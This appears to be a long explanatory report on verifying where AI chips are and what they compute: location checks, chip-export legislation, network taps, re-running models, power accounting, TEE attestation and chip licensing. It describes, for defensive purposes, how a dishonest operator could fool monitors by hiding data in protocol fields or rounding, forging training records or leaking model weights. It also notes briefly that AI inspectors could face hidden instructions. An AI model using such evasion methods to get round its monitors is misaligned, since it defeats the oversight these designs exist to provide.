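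Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the most thorough assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. It compared physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and electronic ways of locating a chip, judging whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner, co-author Jacob Feldgoise explained that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, including GPS and attempts to infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

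The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two remaining methods by cost and by the number of diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario. But all the scenarios come from one model, so their number adds less confidence than it seems to. Counting chips found per dollar also favors a method that can test every chip. A sample audit finds only a few missing chips, but those may be enough to start an investigation that exposes the whole scheme.

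CSET recommends a central timing system, with inspectors following up its leads. It suggests letting companies choose their own method at first. BIS could later require whichever method worked best or keep the choice open. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted outside firms. CSET proposes that an outside organisation certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Super Micro's "friendly" auditor is an example of this risk.

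CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than the language IAPS used two years earlier. CSET also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that limit their net value and have received too little attention. The checks produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they don't physically stop a chip from leaving. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra cost could deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many.

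### A law that lets one control replace another

The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. Members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House within a week. The Act leaves the method open, with options including facility inspections, timed replies and company attestations, which are firms' own declarations about their chips, not the signed reports that chips produce.

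The group in the Super Micro case allegedly produced false leases, so a written declaration would hardly have stopped it. Timed replies would have been much harder to get around, because the dummy servers had no working chips to sign a challenge and the real chips were too far away to answer in time. The group could still have claimed that the servers were in storage and not yet connected, and only a visit could have tested that.

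The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, defends letting companies choose their method partly because inspections are the better option for a data centre that stays offline. But a dishonest company will choose the method that is easiest to cheat. If the government accepts company declarations on equal terms with other methods, the firms it most needs to catch can choose to file declarations, and for them the rule will be only as strong as those declarations.

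Much therefore depends on who makes the choice. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for letting companies decide. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 as leaving the decision to the Commerce Department. Rehman claims no legal expertise but quotes the text at length. That version requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification", which would give Commerce grounds to reject weak evidence, but it qualifies the requirement with "to the maximum extent practicable".

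The committee's text lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one acceptable mechanism. Rehman objects that periodic visits need not be random or at short notice, so an annual visit on a date everyone knows would satisfy the wording.

The bill addresses missing replies. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to write a rule requiring a report to BIS if a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted after a reasonable time for repairs, or if there is evidence of tampering. This would make disconnecting a chip riskier, as long as BIS has the staff to read the reports and act on them.

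The bill would give Commerce a year after enactment to require basic mechanisms, up from 180 days in the first draft. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so those might not arrive for four years. It could keep a central record of each exported chip's location and user but wouldn't have to, and CSET's central system would be hard to run without one.

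Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always approves. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip measures. On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The defence bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, which addresses the renting that a location check cannot detect. The House had not yet voted on it at the time of that report.

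### Can the industry do it?

Chip companies have opposed the tracking rules from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider what they called burdensome requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility first and warned that the rules might cost too much without achieving their aim. In March 2026 the association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

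Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia took a different position in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes the interview, including Foster's admission that Nvidia "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

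Other evidence makes Foster's account believable. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could help prevent smuggling. Locating a cooperative customer's chips is easier than catching a customer who lies, so the product is not conclusive evidence. But together with the H100 demonstration, it makes it hard to defend calling the basic technique "infeasible". "Untested" is fairer, if it means that nobody has run a timing system across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to defeat it.

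Nvidia also disputes the need for location checks. It told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that governments and media had found "insignificant diversion", "a drop in the bucket" beside China's own computing power. But the publicly alleged cases of diversion alone add up to about a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally or made itself, according to Epoch AI's figures.

Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and a check that the licence is valid before the chip can connect. Under the Chip Security Act, a missing reply leads to a report and perhaps a visit, so enforcement depends heavily on how many inspectors BIS can hire. Foster's plan would depend on this far less, because a chip without a valid licence could not connect at all.

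A licence would also depend much more on the hardware than a location check does, because it needs a lock that the owner can't remove as well as a key that the owner can't copy. The Chip Security Act avoids such a lock by stating that it does not require a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside an approved area. Foreign buyers already worry about remote shut-off, and China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the issue in 2025.

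## Watching chips from outside with network taps and power meters

Visits and location checks can show that a chip is where it should be, but not what it is computing. The chip could report its own activity, but a rival government would suspect tampering. Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers mostly stop trying to build a processor that two rivals can both trust. Instead, both sides would watch the untrusted AI chips from outside, with equipment simple enough for either to examine.

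Cankaya's working paper is the fullest statement of this view. In its design, each side relies only on processors made in its own country. The parts that both sides have to trust are physical enclosures and optical components, which carry or block light, and none of them contain digital logic. The system also has to fit existing data centres and use parts already on sale, so that installing it takes weeks or months instead of years. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware.

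### One request, from question to verdict

Suppose someone asks a chatbot a question. The chatbot runs on a few hundred chips in a guarded data centre, and every cable between those chips and the outside world passes through monitoring equipment.

The design depends on hashes, which are short strings of digits computed from data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data or find different data that match it. A company that hands over a hash today therefore commits itself to the data without revealing it.

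The request goes through seven stages:

1. An optical splitter copies the traffic as the question goes in and the answer comes out. The copy goes to a network tap that the verifier relies on.
2. The tap computes a hash for each batch of traffic and sends out only the hashes. It does not separate this question from file transfers or other users' requests.
3. A second splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
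4. The prover keeps the original data and a log stating which hashes belong to which job.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them.
6. The prover feeds the data into isolated computers on its own premises. They check the data against the hashes, reassemble the question and answer, and run the model again to see if it gives the same answer. Screening software then judges whether the rules allowed this use.
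7. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, they release a short answer in a format that both sides settled in advance. When nothing is wrong, this could be just the list of hashes they checked.

The user's question never leaves the site for checking, even in encrypted form. The verifier can also recheck old records with better screening software, so future methods could catch cheating that current ones miss.

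A prover that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the challenge. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the prover may have lied about the job or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the isolated computers produce different results from one another, they release nothing. The last two cases need an investigation, but Cankaya leaves the rules for investigating to later work and to politics.

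Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out the tap in more detail, including how much data each hash should cover. AI models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a predictable template, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. With a single chip as fast as those that mine bitcoin, the verifier could work out a sensible sequence of up to about seven tokens from its hash in a month. Hashing 100 packets of traffic together removes this risk. But if one hash covered a month of traffic, a verifier who challenged it would have to re-run a month of work.

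The prover has to store a lot of data. A site with 100,000 chips serving customers at full speed could produce 1.26 billion gigabytes a year in the least efficient format. By the paper's estimate, hard drives for all of it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the site's cost.

### How both sides can rely on the same equipment

The verifier's tap handles the prover's secrets, so the prover needs to know that the tap isn't leaking them. Splitters let the prover check this. The simplest kind is two fibres with their glass cores fused together, so that light entering one comes out of both. A splitter has no program to corrupt, and an inspector can examine the joint under a microscope. If the design makes splitters easy to swap, either side can also remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

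A malicious tap could hide information in the colour or timing of its light pulses, which a copy of its digital output would not reveal. The prover therefore passes the hashes through its own device, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then back into new light with new timing. This erases anything hidden in the original pulses, but it also gives the prover a chance to alter the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the new signal back to the verifier's equipment, which compares it with the original. Cankaya calls this "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

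The verifier's challenges reach the isolated computers over a one-way link. The link has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. The prover can add splitters to check that no light travels the wrong way.

Ordinary internet traffic also contains fields that a sender can fill in freely, such as some connection numbers, and a prover could hide messages in them. A device called an active warden overwrites these fields with random values. Whoever chose those values could also use them to send messages, so Cankaya and colleagues have the prover and the verifier choose them jointly. Each side commits to a binary number before seeing the other's. They then combine the two numbers digit by digit, writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. If the prover picked 0110 and the verifier picked 1011, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result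 if the other picks at random.

The isolated computers are harder to make trustworthy because they have to run large AI models, and any machine fast enough to do that is too complicated to examine fully. Cankaya divides the work between a small checker, called the instructor, and a fast untrusted machine, called the executor. The instructor gives the executor the model and the question but withholds the answer that the prover recorded, so a sabotaged executor can't copy it. The executor runs the model, and the instructor compares its answer with the recorded one.

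However, the prover supplies the question and might use it to trigger a hidden flaw in the executor. Baker and colleagues discuss the risk of such flaws when a verifier re-runs work on the same kind of chip the prover uses. One remedy they suggest is for the prover to convert its code so that it also runs on the verifier's own hardware.

Cankaya would install at least three sets of these computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set would use different hardware and software, so a single flaw would be unlikely to affect them all. A smaller precedent from nuclear arms control is CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail.

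These isolated computers are themselves a secure enclave, so the design still needs one, but it shrinks the enclave to perhaps three server racks, small enough for both sides to guard very closely. They would need to, because the verifier's machines would handle the prover's models and customer data, and a leak of even a few bits could matter.

### Getting the same answer twice

Re-running a job is a fair test only if an honest prover passes it. But the same model often gives slightly different results for the same question, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add huge quantities of numbers in parallel,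 in an order that depends on the chip's circuits, its software and the number of requests it is processing together.

The verifier could accept near matches, but then a dishonest prover could hide information in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a statistical check would still let the prover hide about 0.1 bits per token. Across 200,000 chips running at full speed, that is about 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the prover controls every answer, but the paper still ranks it as by far the largest leak that would remain in the monitored traffic.

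Fortunately, most of the variation isn't random. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models with unmodified software on several kinds of Nvidia chip. The results were identical to the last bit when these five things stayed the same:

- the model of chip
- the AI model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, in the exact format used
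- the way the operator divides the work among chips
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the number of requests that the chips process together at each step

Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The exceptions came from code that adds partial results in whatever order they finish. Such code is now rare in software for running models, and an operator can avoid it.

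The verifier may not even need the same chips. Cankaya wrote an emulator that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values Cankaya compared in one part of the network. Exact matching also makes rounding useful as evidence, because the rounding will usually change if a prover secretly changes the software or adds an unreported request to a batch.

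The amount of computing needed for emulation is much less certain. Cankaya estimates that a verifier who re-ran 3,200 requests a day would have a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreported 0.1% of its requests. This would take about three server processors, or at least 30 with a tenfold allowance for the extra work of emulation. But one expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip multiplies the work by around 10,000, which would mean 30,000 processors. That figure is probably too high for Cankaya's emulator, which imitates only the chip's arithmetic. But the tenfold allowance is an assumption, and Cankaya has not yet optimised the emulator for speed.

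These results all concern running a finished model. Training code is more likely to add numbers in an unpredictable order, although exact alternatives exist and some leading developers already use them. The emulator also does not yet cover "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their network for each token and include most leading models.

To check training, a verifier would take two successive saved copies of the model and re-run the training between them. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might forge a record that passes this test without doing the training. Making the prover use its training data in a verifiably random order would make forgery harder, but this does not work when the model generates its own training data as it learns.

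Even a perfect match shows only that the job ran as declared. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is simple, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone commit fraud takes judgement. Cankaya would leave such judgements to AI inspectors inside the isolated system. Hausenloy and Li have built an early version, based on Anthropic's Claude, that uses readings such as power and temperature to tell training from ordinary use. Inspectors that read text would also have to resist hidden instructions meant to mislead them.

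### Accounting for every chip-hour

A network tap at the edge of a data centre can't record a job that sends nothing out. The prover could also run a secret job, keep most of the results inside and release only a few words. Compute accounting deals with this by checking that the declared jobs were enough to keep the chips busy. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this check with analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power and temperature.

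The simplest method is to use power meters to count how many hours the chips were active. Suppose 1,000 H100s run for a day, which makes 24,000 chip-hours. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the prover declares 2.88 × 10²² operations, that work should have taken 20,000 chip-hours, which leaves 4,000 unexplained. But the prover may have inefficient software that ran the chips at only a third of peak speed, in which case the declared work would have taken all 24,000 chip-hours. The verifier therefore needs a good estimate of how fast each job could have run, and actual speeds range from below 1% to around 90% of peak.

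Another method estimates the number of operations from the electricity the chips used:

*operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy.*

It is difficult to infer how many operations a chip performed from its energy use, because operations per unit of energy depend on the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moving to and from memory, and the chip's clock speed and temperature. The weather can also have an effect. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

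A verifier could also compare power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. This might expose a secret job that used a normal amount of electricity. Researchers still need to find out whether a prover could finish the declared job early while imitating its usual power pattern, which would free some chips for other work.

A few standard power meters could cover a whole building, but the verifier would have to subtract the power used for cooling and other equipment. Metering each chip would be more precise but might require changes to the servers. Inspectors could read the meters on site, as nuclear inspectors do with their own instruments, and look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Baker and colleagues think that watching from outside will suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing. They expect undeclared computing to become less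 acceptable as developers learn to do more with the same computing power.

Taps inside the data centre would reveal more about secret jobs than taps at the edge of the building, but they would have to handle far more traffic. A tap between servers might have to record 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Links between individual chips can be ten times faster and often use proprietary technology. Taps could store random samples instead, but nobody has worked out how to prove from such samples that the chips ran only the declared job. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the upfront cost of taps at the edge at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre.

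Training complicates this choice because a large training run may use every chip on the site, while a few hundred chips can run a model that answers questions on their own. For such a training run, the monitored area has to cover the whole cluster, or the verifier has to tap the fast internal links after all.

A verifier that only needs to stop training could rely on slow links between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart describe. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from ordinary use. This method is simpler than a tap, but it leaves no record of what the chips did.

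### Timed questions about memory

Taps record data as it moves, while a memory challenge tests what a machine holds at a particular moment. The verifier asks for a random piece of the data that the prover claims to have in a server's memory, and times the reply. Cankaya notes that reading local memory takes about 100 billionths of a second, while fetching it from another server takes 10 to 20 times as long. As with a location check, the prover can delay a reply but can't make distant data arrive sooner than the connection allows.

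The same method can show that a machine has no room for anything secret. The verifier fills all of the memory with random data, which the prover can't compress, and then requests pieces from random places. If the prover has kept 10% of the memory for a hidden model, each request has a 10% chance of being for data the machine no longer holds. Fifty requests would reveal the missing data more than 99% of the time. Filling the memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours, so the verifier could not do this constantly.

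Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition to taps. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by timing alone. Most existing methods need a probe very close to the memory, and a probe for every server would be expensive.

### Proof without showing the data

Cankaya's backup plan would replace the isolated computers with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a prover convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data that went into it. The verifier's machines would never handle the prover's models or customer conversations, so the design would no longer need its small enclave.

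However, these proofs take a lot of computing. Cankaya's figures rest on zkLLM, a 2024 system by Sun, Li and Zhang. It needed about 803 GPU-seconds, or a little over 13 minutes on one AI chip, to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters (learned numbers, mainly weights). At that rate, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day.

Random sampling makes even this rate useful. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. Another 100 GPUs that only produced proofs could check about 11,000 of those requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If no proof failed that day, a verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. In zkLLM's tests, the computing needed for each proof grew roughly with the square root of the model's size, so Cankaya expects a model 100 times larger to need ten times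 as much.

| GPUs producing proofs | Largest share of violations that could remain, 13-billion-parameter model | The same for a model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.028% | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 0.0028% | 0.028% |

The column for the larger model is much less certain, because it extends a trend far beyond the models that Sun, Li and Zhang tested. In a fleet this size, even 0.028% of requests is about 4.8 million a day. A prover that broke the rules that often would have a 95% chance of getting caught each day, so the method should deter mass violations, but it would do little about a single request for help with a weapon.

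A proof that the model ran correctly does not show that the use was allowed, so the prover would also have to prove the result of an agreed screening program. Rounding is also a problem, because these proofs work with whole numbers while AI chips use rounded decimals. To match a chip's output exactly, the proof would have to emulate the chip's rounding, which nobody has yet managed. Standard proof systems also require the prover to reveal the model's basic structure, which many companies would want to keep secret.

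### What the design leaves out and what exists so far

Like the tap, Cankaya's wider system has no method for finding hidden sites, so it also needs a chip register and inspections, or some other way of finding missing chips.

The taps also have to be the only way for information to get out. Equipment can leak information through radio waves or power lines, for example, and a prover might cause such leaks on purpose. Cankaya would use shielding, filters and jamming to keep them below about a thousand bits a second, because stopping them completely is much harder. At that speed, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. A short, valuable answer could still get out in seconds, which is another reason to check that the chips have no time left over for secret jobs.

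Some of the parts are already in everyday use. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, has 60 devices in Frankfurt that tap and timestamp its trading traffic. But nobody has built an active warden with its logic fixed in hardware, as this design would probably require. The most advanced active warden Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch. The version that Cankaya and colleagues simulated in software handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Cankaya also lists more basic unanswered questions, such as how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how to raise an alarm that neither side can suppress.

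Engineers have started to test parts of the approach. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building. It combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a statistical method that accepts close matches, so it won't test exact re-running. Amodo is also working on power analysis and memory wiping. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

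## Controls built into the chip

Software on a chip can observe the chip's work directly, because the model, the data and the instructions all pass through the chip. A verifier using power meters and network taps has to infer that work from outside. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually allow a prover's claims to be checked with smaller margins of error than any other method.

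A built-in control also works whenever the chip does, while an inspector may come only a few times a year. The control can examine secret data in place and release only a short verdict, so the prover doesn't have to put its models on a rival's computers, as it would in Cankaya's design. The control would also stay in a chip smuggled to a hidden site, where there are no taps or meters.

Much of the technology is already in everyday use. CNAS points out that features built into iPhones block unauthorised apps, and that Google uses similar features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

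### How a chip proves what it loaded

Most of these controls rely on a TEE, the protected area in which a chip can run a program out of its owner's reach. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the features that make a TEE work. A typical session has five steps:

1. **Identity.** During manufacture, the maker fixes a unique secret key in the chip's circuits. It also issues certificates showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
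2. **Measured start-up.** A chip starts several programs in turn, each of which loads the next. Before each one runs, the chip computes its hash and adds it to a running record: *new record = hash(old record, hash of next program)*. If someone alters one program, the final record will be different, and no later program can change it back.
3. **Isolation.** The chip encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that no other software can read, including the software the data centre uses to manage the machine.
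4. **Signed report.** The verifier sends a random number, as in a location check, to rule out old reports. The chip returns a report containing that number, the final record and its software versions, signed with a key that the certificates vouch for.
5. **Release.** The verifier compares the record with the one it expected. Only if they match do the owners of the model and the data send the keys that decrypt them.

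A GPU works alongside an ordinary processor, and each needs its own trusted execution environment and attestation report. On Nvidia's chips, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU derives its signing key by combining its built-in secret with measurements of its own system software, so altered software would produce a different key. The user can put the GPU into service once its certificates and report pass the checks.

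The protection has improved with each generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU, but not data in the GPU's main memory or on the fast links between GPUs. This was a serious gap because the largest models need many GPUs at once, and Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, closed it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects the model, the user's questions and the answers in memory and on every link between the chips.

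All of this assumes that nobody can extract the key and that the maker has certified only genuine chips, which rival governments have good reason to doubt.

### Proving that a site runs an approved model

Suppose a rule lets a company offer one approved model, as long as a filter screens every request and a log records every use. Gloria Z suggests that the company could prove its compliance the same way private AI services reassure their customers.

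The company would put the model-running software, the filter and the logging code into one package. An auditor would read the source code, build the package independently and note the record it should produce at start-up. Every server would then have to return a signed report containing that record. The package would hash the model as it loaded and stop if the hash was not on the approved list. Users' requests would arrive encrypted, and only the protected program could read them.

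The auditor would learn, without reading any requests, that all of them went through the filter. A citizens' group could use the same method to check that a government was not using an AI system for surveillance.

Researchers have built versions of several of these parts. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to show that a safety filter ran. It also cites earlier systems that sign the results of a model's performance, fairness or safety tests, using far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. *KNOX* (2026) produces a signed statement for each step of a model's run. One statement ties the rules in force to the user's original request, so the operator can't substitute looser rules later.

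Withholding the model's decryption key until the report passes is a strong safeguard against a cloud company that rents out the chips, but it does little against the developer, who has an unencrypted copy and could run it on other machines without the filter. The big cloud platforms also aren't ready for this kind of audit. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, which let customers send requests to hosted models, did not offer TEE-protected processing of those requests.

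### Certificates that a prover cannot quietly delete

A workload certificate is a signed statement of what a job did. For a training run, it might contain hashes of the code, the data and the finished model, and the number of operations. For a chatbot's answer, it might link the hashes of the model, the question and the answer. A verifier with a full set of certificates could trace a model back through its training without re-running any of it. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version already exists as open-source software.

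*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates with three levels of detail. The simplest is a signed measurement of how much computing a chip has done. A more informative certificate would state whether the job was AI training, ordinary use of a model or something else. The most detailed would cover the model and data, for example by confirming that a dataset contained nothing on building weapons. Provers could try to defeat the simpler versions by adding pointless calculations to disguise a job, or by splitting it among several cloud companies.

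A prover could also hand over the harmless certificates and delete the rest. Baker and colleagues suggest having the chip count the certificates it signs and keep the count in storage that its owner can't alter. If a chip has signed 412 certificates and the prover produces 410, the verifier knows two are missing. Alternatively, the chip could slow down unless the verifier confirmed receiving the latest certificates.

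Making the certificates truthful is harder. The prover would declare which parts of memory hold the model and which hold the training data, and system software would check the declaration against the code and the movement of data. But a prover could hide a forbidden model inside a harmless-looking file, or generate training data inside the cluster so that none arrived from outside. Baker and colleagues list checking these declarations among the field's unsolved problems. A prover might also mix in chips that don't keep certificates, so the compliant chips would have to require proof from every chip they exchanged data with.

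### Permits that run out

Certificates only provide evidence. Preventing a violation requires the chip to stop working. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed design for "offline licensing", in which a chip needs a new permit to keep running after a set amount of work.

Each licence is a small file containing a chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance, signed by the regulator. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. At 1.7 billion ticks a second, a typical speed for an H100, the allowance would last about a week. When the chip starts, it checks the signature, the ID, and that the licence number is higher than the last one it used. It then stores the new number and counts down the allowance. At zero it stops and checks for another licence.

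Licensing doesn't require the chip to ever go online. The owner of a sealed-off data centre could email a list of chip IDs to the regulator and load the licences by hand. The method therefore works at sites where a timed location check can't.

Petrie describes the ways an owner might cheat, and most of the defences depend on something the owner must not be able to read or change.

| Way to cheat | Defence | What the defence depends on |
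|---|---|---|
| Forge a licence | The chip checks the regulator's signature | The regulator keeps its signing key secret |
| Use a licence twice | The chip rejects old licence numbers | Memory that the owner can't rewrite |
| Copy a licence to other chips | Each licence works on one chip | An ID that the owner can't change |
| Load altered or outdated system software | Secure boot, with a counter that blocks old versions | A secret signing key at the maker, and no serious flaw in the current version |
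| Save up licences | The regulator asks for a signed record of use before issuing more | Attestation |
| Interfere with the meter | The chip compares several meters and cancels the allowance if they disagree | Meters that are hard to alter together |

The memory that the owner can't rewrite may be very small. Petrie suggests using spare one-time fuses on the chip, of which there may be only tens or hundreds. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 fuses would support weekly licences for less than two years. For the fuses to last five years, each licence would have to run for about 18 days. Longer licences give a regulator slower control. They also waste more when someone turns off the chip, because in the simplest design it loses the rest of its allowance.

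An ordinary computer could issue weekly licences for OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which would take about three signatures a second. Deciding who should get a licence is much harder. A front company like the one in the Super Micro case could apply in its own name and email the licences to China. The regulator would still need evidence that the applicant had the chips, such as an inspection or a timed reply before each renewal. A chip that didn't reply would then stop working without anyone having to visit. But a chip would also stop if its reply failed for an innocent reason, whereas a location check alone would only raise a false alarm.

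Petrie estimated that a chip company could build a working prototype in three months and a sturdier version in six, using only a software update. Nvidia's published description of the H100 suggests that the chip has the necessary features. Without new hardware, though, the system would be vulnerable to physical attack.

Licensing also gives the regulator a way to shut down someone else's computers. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which the prover issues its own licences from a few known chips and the verifier monitors everything sent to and from those chips, so the verifier would see every licence but couldn't refuse one.

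A chip could limit how many other chips it can exchange data with, instead of how much work it does. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that encrypt everything they send to each other and share keys only with approved partners. The manufacturer could fix the group at the factory, or a regulator could raise and lower a cap on its size. This would enforce the limit on large training runs that Scher and Thiergart wanted inspectors to check by following cables. It would probably need encryption hardware on the chips' fast links, which the H100 lacked but Blackwell has. A few hacked chips could pass results between groups meant to stay separate, whereas evading licensing on the same scale would require defeating the lock on every chip.

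### The CNAS plan and what companies have built since

Much of this work grew out of *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for CNAS (2024) in collaboration with IAPS. Petrie's design builds on it and on related work by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. The CNAS plan centres on a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless it had current, approved software and, where the rules required one, a current licence. The software requirement would force owners to install security fixes.

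Existing security features could not withstand a well-funded attacker who had the chip in hand, so CNAS proposed introducing the controls in stages. First, a software update would add a basic licence to chips going to countries with a high risk of smuggling. Tamper-evident hardware would come next, for use against opponents who will spend heavily to cheat but don't want to get caught. Later generations of chips would move towards tamper-proof hardware, for use against opponents who don't care whether they get caught.

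CNAS estimated that leading firms could harden the hardware in 18 months to four years, which meant between mid-2025 and early 2028 if they started at once. It wanted the Commerce Department to persuade them by promising better access to export markets for chips with the right features. It also proposed a public prize for finding security flaws in current AI chips.

By the end of 2024, CNAS was putting more weight on what could be done immediately. Its *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recommended country-level location checks, which it considered ready to use, and more research on mechanisms for higher-stakes purposes. It warned that rushed designs could force a choice between security and usability, and gave as a cautionary example the Clipper chip, an American government encryption device with a back door that let officials read private data.

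Since then, companies have made the most progress on the parts of the plan that customers will pay for. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises TEEs on three generations of GPU: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a whole rack of chips, and Nvidia says it runs at close to normal speed with the protection on. Customers can move a model into the protected area without rewriting their code.

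Operating licences are much less developed. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, but O'Gara and colleagues described research on licensing for AI chips as "nascent" in 2025. Leading AI chips also lacked the dedicated security module that year. Baker and colleagues noted that Nvidia's GPUs instead used a processor with broader duties, which is harder to secure. They warned that chips with weak security might eventually need replacing.

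Governments have started to fund the next steps. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) announced a research programme involving its technology department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. Possible projects include a way to verify that a system is running exactly the approved model weights, and attestation that covers everything from the hardware to the components of AI agents.

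### Private AI services and a government pilot

The best evidence that attestation can work at scale comes from consumer products. WhatsApp wanted to offer AI features, such as help with writing messages, without letting its parent company, Meta, read people's chats. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service that handles AI requests inside TEEs. The service runs on protected AMD and Nvidia hardware, according to *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide that Meta was still updating in October 2026. Apple, Google and the smaller company Tinfoil have similar designs.

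In these services, software on the user's device checks the report before it sends any data, much as an auditor would. Gloria Z concludes optimistically that companies are already paying to solve many of the problems a regulator would face, because there is a market for privacy. But a company selling privacy mainly has to satisfy its customers, and has little to gain from securing the system against a government. A state hiding a training run would have physical access to the chips and perhaps influence over their maker.

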